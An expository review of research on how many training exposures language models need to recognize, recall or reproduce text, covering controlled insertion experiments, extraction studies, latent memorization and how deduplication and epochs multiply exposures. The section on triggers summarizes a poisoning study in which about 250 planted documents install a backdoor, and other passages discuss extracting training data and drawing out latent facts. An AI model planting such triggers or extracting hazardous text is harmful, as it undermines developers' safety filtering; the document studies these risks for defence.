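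This curve starts to rise after more exposures than Lu and Zhang's, even though picking one of four answers is easier than producing one. Gaber and colleagues' questions were not copied from the training text, which makes their test harder. Each exposure also made up a much smaller share of its batch, about 20 tokens in 1.6 million. Either difference could shift the curve substantially, so the number of exposures required for recall depends heavily on how the model is trained and tested.

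Multiple-choice accuracy can also be misleading. In a second set of facts, about imaginary people with common names, accuracy started at 60%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. Gaber and colleagues suspect that information about real people with the same names had leaked in, or that the questions were poorly made. They also found that exposures in one language helped very little with answering in another. When the 360-million-parameter model answered in English or Arabic, an exposure in the other language helped only 0.9% as much as one in the same language. At 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%.

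### Rare facts in Wikipedia

Mentions of real facts are harder to count, because writers use nicknames and pronouns. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) automatically labelled the people, places and other entities mentioned throughout English Wikipedia, including mentions such as "the team" or "his hometown". They trained models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on these 3.6 billion tokens of text for between one and six epochs. They measured a fact's frequency by counting the text chunks that mention both its subject and its answer.

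The researchers tested the largest model every 20,000 updates on PopQA, a set of short questions about entities that range from famous to obscure. They report that the model learned 8% of the facts that had appeared in only 1 to 10 chunks between two tests. It also forgot some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times, so frequency alone does not determine which facts a model can recall.

The result for rare facts shows that a model can learn some of them, but not that one mention is enough. The count covers only the interval between two tests, so the model may have trained on other mentions earlier. A chunk that names both entities may not state how they are related. The researchers also counted a fact as learned if the model answered one question about it correctly, and some answers, such as a person's country, are fairly easy to guess.

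Increasing the size of these models from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved recall of facts found in at least 100 chunks but made little difference to rarer ones. Training on more data seems to have helped more. OLMo-2-1B, which trained on about 4 trillion tokens, answered 13.9% of all PopQA questions correctly, compared with 7.4% for the Wikipedia models. Gottesman and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to rare facts, probably because a larger collection of web pages mentions many of them more often.

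### Hubble: copies, corpus size and timing

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled experiment on the number of exposures in *HUBBLE*. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. Into this data they inserted book passages, invented biographies, questions from standard tests and other text, randomly assigning each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also trained a second version of each model in the same way but without the insertions.

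The researchers first removed web documents that closely matched the inserted texts, so the number of copies was accurate. They also chose at random which texts to insert, so those inserted once were, on average, no easier or more predictable than those left out. A difference between the two groups should therefore come from the exposure.

Recognition after one exposure was barely better than chance. The table shows how often a model trained on 500 billion tokens gave a higher average log-probability to an inserted text than to one that was left out. Chance is 0.50.

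| Model | Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Book passages | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 1B | Biographies | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 1B | Exam questions | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 8B | Book passages | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8B | Biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
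| 8B | Exam questions | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scores in the first column mean little. The 8B twin, which had never trained on any of these texts, scored 0.52 on the book passages that the other model saw once, so more than half of the apparent effect there is noise. More elaborate detection scores raised the figure for texts inserted once to at most 0.58. These results are close to the 51.9% that Banaei and colleagues found for single exposures by comparing log-probabilities in a similar way.

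The larger model needed fewer copies to reach a similar score. In the table, its scores at 4 and 16 copies are close to those of the 1B model at 16 and 64 copies, so increasing the parameters about sevenfold had roughly the same effect as quadrupling the exposures. Size barely helped the Wikipedia models with rare facts, which seems to conflict with this result, but those models were much smaller and had to answer questions, which is a harder test than recognition.

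Recall depended heavily on how much information the prompt contained. After 16 exposures, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens was right almost every time when the prompt included the rest of a person's biography and the model only had to choose the missing detail from a list. It was much less accurate when the prompt gave only the person's name. Reproducing text word for word also took more exposures than recognizing it. For Wikipedia passages, the same model's log-probabilities showed a clear effect at 4 copies, but it did not get better at continuing a passage exactly until 16.

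The model also learned some details in a biography much better than others. Even after many exposures, it had trouble choosing a person's occupation when given only their name and nationality, although it could choose most other details almost perfectly. It could complete a long identification code after reading the rest of the biography, but could not produce the code from the name alone. A model that has learned one fact from a document therefore may not have learned the others. If that also holds for technical documents, a model might remember the purpose of a procedure but not its quantities, or the reverse.

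A single exposure helped most clearly with the test questions. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one insertion raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. HellaSwag and PIQA are multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning. PopQA is the most relevant of the three because the model has to produce a factual answer without seeing any options.

This result does not prove that a model can learn any fact from one document. The inserted text contained the question followed by its answer, so the test repeated the training text almost exactly. PopQA also asks about real entities, so other web pages may already have made the right answer almost as probable as the alternatives. One more exposure could then have been enough to make it the most probable. This matters for hazardous knowledge because a dangerous document may add one missing detail to a subject that the training data already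 covers well.

Other results suggest that such gains are narrow. After training on reworded versions of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the models did no better than chance on the original questions. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, models trained on a question in one format and tested on it in another did worse than they did on unseen questions. Training on some of a test's questions generally did little to improve performance on the rest, apart from small gains on PopQA and some versions of HellaSwag.

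Wei and colleagues also expected the models to memorize passages from popular books better than those from obscure ones, because the web contains more discussion of popular books. They found no noticeable difference at 1 billion parameters and only a slight one at 8 billion. This weakens the idea that familiar subjects are always easier to learn, though remembering the wording of a novel is different from learning a new fact about a known subject.

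Memory of the same inserted texts was also weaker on nearly every test when the model trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, an effect Wei and colleagues call dilution. Four evenly spaced copies would be about 12,000 updates apart in the shorter run and 60,000 apart in the longer one, so the model has more time to forget each copy before the next. This fits the learnability threshold that Chang and colleagues proposed.

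Dilution protects a model only if the amount of hazardous text stays fixed while the corpus grows. A developer who adds five times as many web pages from the same sources will probably also add about five times as many copies of any hazardous text, unless the filter improves. Dilution is more likely to help if the hazardous document is isolated, or if the additional data come from sources that contain almost no hazardous material.

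To study timing, the researchers trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens and inserted the texts only during one half or one quarter of training. When the texts were inserted in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. Saved versions of the models showed that memorization of passages inserted 256 times rose during the insertions and decayed after they stopped. When the texts were inserted only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the insertions were spread across the whole run.

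The number of exposures is therefore a poor predictor of recall unless one also knows when they happened. Timing made little difference in Banaei and colleagues' experiment, but their learning rate fell to zero, whereas in Hubble it fell only to a tenth of its peak. Hubble recommends placing sensitive data early in training. Developers cannot do this for a document that nobody has noticed, but they could place whole sources early if those sources are more likely to contain hazardous text.

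### What the singleton-rate argument proves

A theoretical result about facts that appear once can look like evidence that models fail to learn them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, set out to explain why models confidently state things that are false. They define the singleton rate as the share of statements in the training data whose fact appears exactly once. In simplified form, their result is:

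error rate ≥ singleton rate − calibration error − small corrections

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often statements are true, so that about 70% of the statements it gives a 70% probability are true. The corrections are small when there are many training statements and each question has many possible wrong answers.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements about when small towns were founded, and 200 of them are about towns that appear only once. The singleton rate is then 20%. The result implies that a calibrated model will give the wrong date for roughly 20% or more of towns when the questions follow the same pattern as the training data.

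The reasoning goes back to a statistical method called Good–Turing estimation. If we shuffle the 1,000 statements, the town in the last one is absent from the first 999 only if it appears once in the whole set. The chance of this is 200 in 1,000. The next question someone asks is much like one more random statement, so there is about a 20% chance that it concerns a town the model has never encountered. If founding dates follow no pattern, the model can only guess when that town was founded.

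The errors in this argument therefore come from facts that never appear in the training data. The argument uses facts that appear once only to estimate how many facts never appear. A model that perfectly memorized every founding date after one exposure would still satisfy the inequality, and Kalai and colleagues use a model that memorizes its training data to show that their bound is nearly the best possible. The result does not show that a model fails to learn from a single document.

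The argument also depends on assumptions that fit some kinds of knowledge better than others. It assumes that the training statements are correct and independent of one another, and that the questions come from the same distribution as those statements. It also treats each fact as arbitrary, with the right answer drawn at random from many equally likely ones. This is roughly true of founding dates but not of many technical facts. A model that knows enough chemistry may be able to work out a detail it has never read, and may need less training on a document to remember it.

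### Why a trigger needs few documents

Another result seems to contradict Hubble's finding on dilution. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported that about 250 planted documents could install a triggered behaviour in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models had trained on far more ordinary text.

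The two experiments measured different things. To learn a trigger, a model has to associate an unusual phrase with a fixed kind of response. All 250 documents repeat this association, and little else in training weakens it because ordinary text almost never contains the phrase. If the response is meaningless text, for example, the model can produce it without learning any facts about the world. To answer a question about the Orlebeck recipe, it would have to store several specific details, connect them to the right subject and retrieve them when the question is worded differently from the training text.

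The number of copies also helps explain why the results differ. Dilution is easiest to see in the steep part of the curve, where a small change in learning greatly changes the outcome. At 256 copies, even Hubble's 1B model trained on 500 billion tokens recognized the inserted texts almost perfectly. The effect of a simple trigger may likewise have reached its maximum by 250 documents. The largest models in the poisoning experiments also had the most training data, and their greater ability to learn may have offset some of the dilution, whereas Hubble compared models of the same size.

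The result shows that a small, roughly fixed number of documents can change a model's behaviour even when the corpus is very large. But the result is for 250 documents rather than one, and a response to a trigger is not evidence that the model has acquired hazardous knowledge.

### How far the curves apply to frontier models

In every study described here, models recalled facts better when those facts had appeared more often in training, and each further exposure eventually helped less. This pattern probably holds for the most capable current models, but we can't assume that recall becomes likely after the same number of exposures. Lu and Zhang's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and even the largest Hubble model has only 8 billion.

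Larger models should need fewer exposures. In Hubble's table, a sevenfold increase in parameters has roughly the same effect as four times as many exposures. If that trend held for two more sevenfold increases, one exposure would affect a model of about 400 billion parameters about as much as 16 exposures affected the 8B model. After 16 exposures, the 8B model ranked inserted texts above unseen ones 73% to 90% of the time. This rough estimate extends a trend based on only two model sizes, and it concerns recognition, so recall from a bare question would still be harder.

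That calculation also holds the training data fixed at 500 billion tokens. Llama 3, an open-weight family released in 2024, trained on about 15 trillion, or 30 times as many. If dilution continues to weaken memory at that scale, it could cancel some or all of the advantage of larger models for a document that appears only once. Low-precision training may also reduce that advantage, although Lu and Zhang say it is unknown whether their multiplier grows or shrinks in larger models. The evidence does not show whether these effects outweigh the advantage of size.

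Tests of rare-fact recall in larger models do not settle it either. BLOOM is far larger than the models in the controlled studies, yet it correctly answered only about a quarter of the questions that had around ten relevant documents in its training data. But it dates from 2022 and was trained on much less text than recent models. A newer model might answer many more obscure questions because it learns more from each exposure, or because its training data mention those facts more often. Separating these explanations would require counting how often the newer models' training data mention each fact.

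A developer of a frontier model therefore cannot treat ten exposures, or any other number from these studies, as a safe limit. The curves also describe averages. If a model recalls only 1% of the facts that appear once in its training data, it will usually recall nothing from a single missed document, but it would recall about ten facts from 1,000 missed documents that each contain one such fact.

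## Extracting text that a model saw only once

Researchers have extracted long passages that occur in only one training document, but in most of these cases the model had probably trained on the text, or close variants of it, many times. In the most direct test, a model could reproduce only about 12 tokens of a passage after one exposure. But models store information that ordinary prompts do not bring out, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that a model learned nothing.

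### Repetition within one document

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 that looked likely to contain memorized text. GPT-2's developers helped them confirm that 604 of these contained text copied word for word from the training data. Some of this text, including the usernames of six people in an online chat, came from a single document.

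For such cases they introduced k-eidetic memorization, in which some prompt makes a string s the model's most likely continuation and

|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k

Here X is the set of training examples, and the left-hand side is the number of examples that contain s. For GPT-2, each web page is one example, so k counts web pages, however often each one repeats s. If the Orlebeck leaflet printed its founding date at the foot of forty pages, k would still be 1 because the whole leaflet is one example.

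Carlini and colleagues point this out. They list nine random strings that GPT-2 memorized, each from a single document in which it occurred between 10 and 311 times. GPT-2 trained for about 12 epochs, so it processed even the rarest string about 120 times, though several of those occurrences may have fallen in the same update.

They also tested whether GPT-2 could reproduce web links that appeared between 8 and 359 times on a single page. In 10,000 attempts, the largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced every link that occurred at least 33 times and none of the three that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest model produced no links. Over 12 epochs, 33 occurrences amount to about 400 exposures, so this famous demonstration of memorization from "one document" involved far more than a single exposure.

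Newer experiments control how often the model sees each passage. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained 3-billion-parameter models on about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts that appeared between 1 and 128 times. They first removed duplicates and any excerpts that a comparison model could already predict unusually well. To test a passage, they gave the model 100 tokens and checked whether it assigned the next 32 a combined probability of at least 0.1%. The model with ordinary left-to-right training passed on 3,279 of about 337,000 passages, or under 1%, even though some had appeared 128 times.

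That figure may understate what the model could reproduce, because most passages came from the middle of an excerpt and the model had memorized openings better. Even so, von Arx and Dieudonné conclude that memorization requires substantial repetition. This fits Hubble, where exact continuation of Wikipedia passages improved only at 16 copies. In ordinary training, further repetitions added less and less, consistent with earlier findings that extraction rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies.

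### Why some cases only look like single exposures

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, investigated apparent exceptions in Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model, prompted with at most 32 tokens of it, could reproduce the next 32 exactly. Of the sequences the 6.9-billion-parameter model memorized, 94% occurred at least once in every five million training examples. The researchers read the remaining 6% and sorted them into four types.

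| Type | Share | Why the model can produce the text |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | It is a standard text, and the prompt usually supplies the details that vary |
| Variation | 21% | Other versions exist with different spacing, punctuation or wording |
| Induction | 17% | It continues a pattern, such as a numbered list or a repeated phrase |
| Composition | 8% | It combines common patterns by a rule that the prompt makes clear |

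In some of these cases, the search for exact matches had missed other copies. In others, a version of the model saved before training reached the passage could already reproduce it. That is strong evidence against memorization, because the model had not yet seen the document.

Sorting existing cases can miss real exceptions, so Huang and colleagues also ran an experiment. They took partly trained Pythia models, placed one new 256-token sequence in a single batch and continued training for 200 updates. Every ten updates, they tried many prompts from the sequence and recorded the longest continuation that the model reproduced exactly. With batches of 128 examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model peaked at about 12 tokens, give or take 3.7. When the researchers shuffled a sequence's tokens, the models reproduced only about 5. Much of the longer stretch seems to depend on the model's general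 knowledge of language.

The conditions in this test were more favourable to memorization than those in pretraining. Pythia's pretraining batches contain 1,024 examples, eight times as many as the batches in this test, and the memorized stretch got shorter as batches grew. Huang and colleagues also started the test with a fresh optimizer, which they note gives the first few batches an unusually large effect, and they put the new sequence in the first batch.

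They conclude that models smaller than 6.9 billion parameters are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary sequence after one exposure in pretraining. The evidence supports this for typical passages, but 16 sequences are far too few to detect memorization that occurs in one passage in a thousand. Larger models might also memorize better. In related tests with repeated exposures, the larger Pythia model memorized longer stretches than the smaller one, and versions from later in training did better than earlier ones.

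### Reciting, reconstructing and recollecting

In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) divide memorized text into three categories. A model recites text that has many copies in the training data, such as a software licence. It reconstructs text that follows an obvious pattern, such as a list of rising numbers. Any other memorized text counts as recollection, which the researchers compare to a person remembering something after encountering it once.

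Their definition of recollection is broader than that comparison suggests. They required at least six copies for recitation, so a recollected sequence may have up to five. They also counted only repeating phrases and rising number sequences as reconstruction, so many of the templates and variations that Huang and colleagues found would count as recollection.

Recollected sequences made up 4.49% of all memorized sequences in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter model. Their share also rose during most of the largest model's training. Larger models memorize more text of every kind, so the number of recollected sequences grew faster with model size than their share did.

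The examples are less worrying than the trend. The recollected prose is often legal or religious text that exists in many slightly different versions, and the recollected code largely follows templates. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized small differences between versions. A model could memorize a hazardous document with a standard format in the same way, since it would already know most of the wording. But the details that make such a document dangerous often don't appear in any standard text.

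### Can a once-seen sequence disappear and return?

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, report that a model retains some sequences after seeing them once, even when it seems to have forgotten them. They studied saved versions of Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, another open model. To exclude easy cases, they kept only sequences that a compression program could not shorten much. They also repeated the analysis after removing any sequence that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another training example.

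The researchers gave each saved version of the model 32 tokens of a sequence and compared its output with the true next 64 tokens. They counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, so a perfect copy scores zero. This measure is more forgiving than requiring an exact match, because one wrong word does not make the whole passage count as forgotten.

The models had not memorized the vast majority of sequences. Across the tracked sequences, scores rose and fell between saved versions but showed no overall trend. The spread of scores did not grow either, as it would have if later training had made each memory drift at random. Some sequences needed more than 50 edits at update 10,000 but fewer than 10 at some point in the following 10,000 updates, apparently without another exposure. Duan and colleagues call this latent memorization. Testing only the final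 model could miss such a sequence.

Two further results support this conclusion. Latent sequences had a clearly lower loss than sequences the model had not memorized or had not yet encountered. A separate recovery test also recovered latent sequences but failed on the other two groups. Sampling more outputs did not recover the latent sequences, even with 200 attempts at each of four levels of randomness.

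Much of the apparent conflict between this result and that of Huang and colleagues comes from how the two groups chose their sequences. Huang and colleagues measured what usually happens to a new passage, using 16 examples, while Duan and colleagues searched a large amount of text for exceptions. The results could both be correct, because a model could forget nearly every passage and still retain a few. The forgetting curves of Chang and colleagues describe averages, so they don't rule out a few retained passages either.

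Researchers disagree about what the exceptions are. The examples that Duan and colleagues print look a lot like the templates and variations in Huang and colleagues' table. One is an automatic notice that directs Spanish speakers in an Ubuntu chat room to other channels. Later versions of the model wrote a differently worded notice, with an instruction that does not appear in the original continuation. The model had most likely learned other versions of the notice from other chat logs. Another example is a blog disclaimer much like those on many other sites. Small changes between versions could keep every run of text they share below 30 tokens, so the filter would treat each version as unique.

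If most latent sequences are like this, they could disappear and return without the model having a hidden memory of one document. The model may have learned several versions of a notice, and the version it is most likely to produce may change during training. The low loss would also fit this explanation, because familiar wording is easy to predict. The comparison with unseen sequences does not rule this explanation out, because the researchers picked latent sequences that the model could reproduce at some point but do not describe picking the unseen ones that way.

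A few printed examples cannot show how common the problem is, and the model may have memorized some of the other sequences. A stronger test would be to train a second model without the sequences and check whether it ever produces them. Latent memorization after a truly single exposure is plausible but unproven.

### Separating memory from good prediction

A capable model can sometimes produce a passage it never memorized because the passage is predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, show how easily this can mislead researchers. They reproduced an earlier test in which a specially chosen prompt made a model output a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same method also produced a remark that a basketball player made long after the model's training data ended.

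Their solution is to compare each training passage with similar passages that the model cannot have trained on, such as newer Wikipedia articles. They use probabilistic extraction, which means calculating how likely the model is to generate a passage instead of waiting for it to appear. They then compare the passage's score with those of N unseen passages:

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) ÷ (N + 1)

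Suppose a tester compares a sentence from the Orlebeck leaflet with 999 similar sentences from unseen leaflets, and none scores as high. Then p is 0.001. If the unseen sentences are a fair match, a sentence the model had never trained on would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of outscoring them all.

The length of the passage makes a large difference, because a model can sometimes predict a short passage it has never seen. Given the preceding text from Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B produced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of training passages, but also for about 1.84% of unseen ones. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore probably good predictions rather than memory. The 12 tokens in Huang and colleagues' experiment are not much longer, and they took the best result from many prompts, so their model may also have predicted some of those tokens rather than remembered them.

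Longer passages can also be predictable if they are standard text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) includes a novel that was not in the models' training data. The researchers could extract nothing from it except the copyright notice.

### Searching the whole training corpus

Carlini and colleagues had to ask GPT-2's developers to check their results, but some newer models have fully public training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech built searchable indexes of three such datasets for *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026). They tested Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model; DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further on mostly Danish text; and OLMo 3 32B.

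For each dataset, they sampled 1,000 documents, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and generated ten continuations. The table shows how often the next 50 tokens matched the source, grouped by how many times the full 100-token passage occurs in the training data. The number of passages is in parentheses.

| Model | Dataset | Occurs once | 2 to 9 times | 10 or more times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
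| Comma | Common Pile | 0.9% (938) | 1.1% (36) | 48.5% (26) |
| DFM Decoder | Common Pile | 0.8% (938) | 0.6% (36) | 45.0% (26) |
| DFM Decoder | Dynaword (Danish) | 0.6% (941) | 4.4% (57) | 100.0% (2) |
| OLMo 3 | Dolma 3 | 0.2% (86) | 0.9% (703) | 2.8% (211) |

The first column reports that models reproduce up to 0.9% of passages, but they may have trained on those passages more than once. Comma trained on 2 trillion tokens from a dataset of about 464 billion, so it trained on the average passage about four times. DFM Decoder trained on roughly 20 billion tokens from Dynaword, which contains 6.8 billion, so the average there is about three times.

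The OLMo 3 figure is too uncertain to help much. Only 86 of its sampled passages occurred once, and 0.2% of their roughly 860 outputs is about two outputs, which could both have come from the same passage.

Near-duplicates also cause problems because the search counts only exact matches. Two pages that carry the same licence with different names in it may each look unique. Few passages in Dolma 3 occur just once, partly because many copies of a passage are in neighbouring documents that are almost identical.

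Longer passages are especially likely to look unique, because there is more room for small differences between copies. Barmina and colleagues also searched for any stretch of at least 50 tokens that matched any training document, not just the source. In Comma's outputs from the same prompts, 44% of the longest matches occurred only once when they counted the whole stretch, but only 19% did when they counted just the first 50 tokens of each match.

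Some of the extracted passages were probably memorized. Barmina and colleagues cite a comparison by Cooper and colleagues, in which OLMo 2 32B reproduced 50-token continuations for 0.74% of training passages but only 0.02% of unseen ones. The rates of 0.6% to 0.9% in the table are well above the 0.02% for unseen passages, although the models and texts differ. The extracted passages are most likely a mixture of standard text, near-copies and a small number of passages that the model memorized after a few exposures, so the table gives no reliable estimate of memorization after one exposure.

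The prompt also matters a lot. When models were prompted with the opening of a training document, between 9.0% and 13.6% of outputs contained a matching stretch of at least 50 tokens. When they were prompted with everyday sentences, at most 0.9% did. Someone who wants the contents of a hazardous document may not have its exact opening, so tests that supply it can overstate how easily they could extract the rest.

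### What a failed extraction leaves open

A model may have memorized a passage even if a particular prompt fails to extract it. When Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with "3.14159", it continued pi correctly for 25 digits, but with the prompt "pi is 3.14159" it continued for 799. They concluded that their attack had greatly underestimated how much the model had memorized. The amount of text extracted is therefore a lower bound on the amount a model has stored.

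A model's token probabilities can show that it has memorized a passage even if no realistic number of attempts would reproduce it. Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token passage from a book could show signs of memorization in Llama 3.1 70B when the model's probability of generating it was as low as 10⁻²⁷. That is a typical probability of about 29% for each correct token, which is high for unpredictable text. But the model would almost certainly fail to generate all 50 tokens correctly in a trillion attempts.

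They therefore call a memorized passage "extractable" only if a model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect courts to take a similar approach in copyright cases, treating a model as containing a copy of a work only if someone can easily extract it. That standard may be too narrow for hazardous knowledge, since exact wording matters less and users can train an open-weight model further.

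Facts can also be in a model without appearing in its answers. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They call a fact "encoded" if the model can supply it after reading the original article up to that point. They call it "known" if the model can answer questions about it without that help. For each question q, they graded eight answers and calculated the share that were correct, g(q). The two definitions are:

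encoded: g(q) > 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that include the original text

known: g(q) > 0.5 on all four questions without it

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts. Reasoning first let them recall many of these, leaving 11% to 12% that they had encoded but still could not recall.

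Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact needs only one success to count as encoded but four to count as known. Two of the four questions also reverse the fact, for example by giving the town's founding year and asking for the town. The gap is still informative because it is much larger for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, close to the 99.5% for the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning first, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the obscure pages, compared with 84.6% from the popular ones.

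These facts are not examples of single exposures, because an obscure Wikipedia article may have many copies on other sites, and developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training. But the result suggests that a rare fact may be in a frontier model's parameters even when the model cannot answer a question about it. This is less likely in small models. In the Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Most controlled exposure experiments use small models, so they may underestimate how much larger models store.

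*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes earlier research in which models ranked a correct answer above the incorrect ones but failed to produce it even after extensive sampling. A developer who tests for hazardous knowledge with open-ended questions could therefore miss some of what a model knows.

Weakly stored facts may also be easier to bring out through fine-tuning. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B the official codes for 800 medical terms. Before fine-tuning, the model's most likely answer was correct for only 2.8% of them. For some of the others, at least one of 50 random samples was correct, which the researchers took as a sign of latent knowledge. The model learned terms with latent knowledge in 2.9 epochs on average, compared with 11.4 for the rest.

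Someone who fine-tunes a model on a fact must already have that fact, so faster learning alone gives an attacker little. Fine-tuning would help an attacker more if training on some facts brought out others. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tested this by fine-tuning a model on codes for genetic terms and withholding half of the codes. The model then produced 5.8% of the withheld codes that it had previously got wrong, and more often for terms with latent knowledge. They counted a code if the model got it right after any of the 20 epochs, so the share it could give reliably may be lower. It is also unknown how often the model had encountered these codes in pretraining, and a fact from a single document would probably leave a much weaker trace.

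## How one source document becomes several exposures

When a filter misses one file, the model may still train on its contents many times, through repeated epochs, copies on other websites and rewrites by a language model. A developer auditing a dataset can estimate the total for any one fact:

exposures = copies in the dataset × versions of each copy that state the fact × epochs

The versions are the original text and any rewrites. The formula assumes that the developer treats every copy and version alike, which is rarely exactly true, but it shows how small numbers at each step multiply.

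### Repeating the best data

Good text is scarce, so developers often train on it more than once. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models that trained for four epochs on about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, or 2.28 trillion tokens in total, so each document gave each model four exposures.

Repeating a whole dataset also spaces those exposures widely. On average, the model trains on 570 billion tokens between exposures to the same document. In the worked example from Chang and colleagues, the gain from earlier exposures reached zero after about 105 billion tokens, although their estimate with the slowest decay put that point at about 1.1 trillion. A model may therefore learn a rare fact less well from four exposures spread over four epochs than from four close together.

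A small source can repeat much sooner if it sits inside a large mixture. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) studies this case, in which the number of repetitions follows from three quantities:

repetitions = share of training given to the source × total training tokens ÷ tokens in the source

Suppose a developer gives 2% of a one-trillion-token training run to a collection of medical papers that contains 5 billion tokens. That 2% is 20 billion tokens, so the model trains on every paper four times without anyone having to choose particular papers to repeat.

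A document can also be repeated across training stages. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the main training stage of that open model used about one epoch of a 5.9-trillion-token mix. The second stage reused some of the highest-quality pretraining data, and the third combined long documents with data from the second. A model would train at least three times on a document chosen for all three stages, with relatively little training after the last exposure to erase what it learned.

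*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists an epoch count for every source, which makes this kind of repetition easier to audit. In the second phase, however, the model trained on about 6.6 trillion tokens from a pool of 6.3 trillion that already included the planned repeats, so a source listed at three epochs would have had slightly more than three.

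A hazardous document could be more likely than an ordinary web page to be in the data that is repeated during training. Developers often choose that data with a classifier that gives high scores to educational or technical writing, and a hazardous scientific paper that filtering missed might score well.

### Copies that deduplication misses

Web data contains many copies of the same documents even before a developer repeats anything. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open training dataset, gives two common causes: crawlers save the same address more than once, and several online newspapers publish the same article. Removing repeated addresses cut the number of documents by 53.2%, and removing exact copies cut the remainder by 14.9%.

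Exact matching misses near-copies, such as the same article under a different site menu. MinHash, a common method for finding them, compares compact fingerprints of the short word sequences in each document. *DataComp-LM* (2024) applied it to several datasets that had already been deduplicated. MinHash would have removed another 36% of Dolma's non-empty documents and 85% of DCLM-Baseline, a widely used dataset of 3.2 billion documents.

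If the search kept one document from each group of near-copies, an 85% removal rate means the average group in DCLM-Baseline had almost seven documents. A few very large groups of template pages could account for much of that average, so a typical article may have far fewer copies.

Some duplicates remain because developers split large datasets into pieces, called shards, and deduplicate each one separately, which misses copies in different shards. DCLM-Baseline had 100 shards. *DataComp-LM* also tested two versions of another dataset, RefinedWeb. Searching for duplicates across each whole version removed 45% of the one deduplicated in 16 shards but nothing from the official one.

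Claims that a model saw a document only once are hard to take literally. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model that trained for 0.89 epochs, so that "no document is seen twice". But the training data combined DCLM-Baseline with another web collection, FineWeb-Edu, and the developers did not remove near-copies between the two. The model could easily have trained on the same article twice, as two different files.

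Some developers deliberately put copies back after deduplication, because a page that many sites reproduce may be better than average. *FineWeb2* (2025) calls this "rehydration". It describes an earlier scheme in which a document with a handful of near-copies entered training three times, one with several hundred eight times, and one with more than 1,000 ten times. FineWeb2 instead sets the weights by checking how often its quality filters reject documents from duplicate groups of each size. Under either scheme, deduplication reduces the number of exposures but still leaves more than one.

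An auditor who searches for exact copies will usually count too few. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counted sentences with a searchable index of the training data and notes that a curly quotation mark or a moved line break is enough to hide a copy. The index for the OLMo 2 models also omitted their final training stage. A count of zero can mean that the search failed, so the researchers began every batch of searches with a sentence they knew was in the data.

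### Quotation and translation

Other writers can spread a fact without copying the whole document. If a travel blog quotes the sentence about Orlebeck's founding, the model gets another exposure to the founding date, 1683, but not to the plum bread recipe. Deduplication would keep the blog post because most of its text is new. The model can therefore get many more exposures to one fact in a document than to another.

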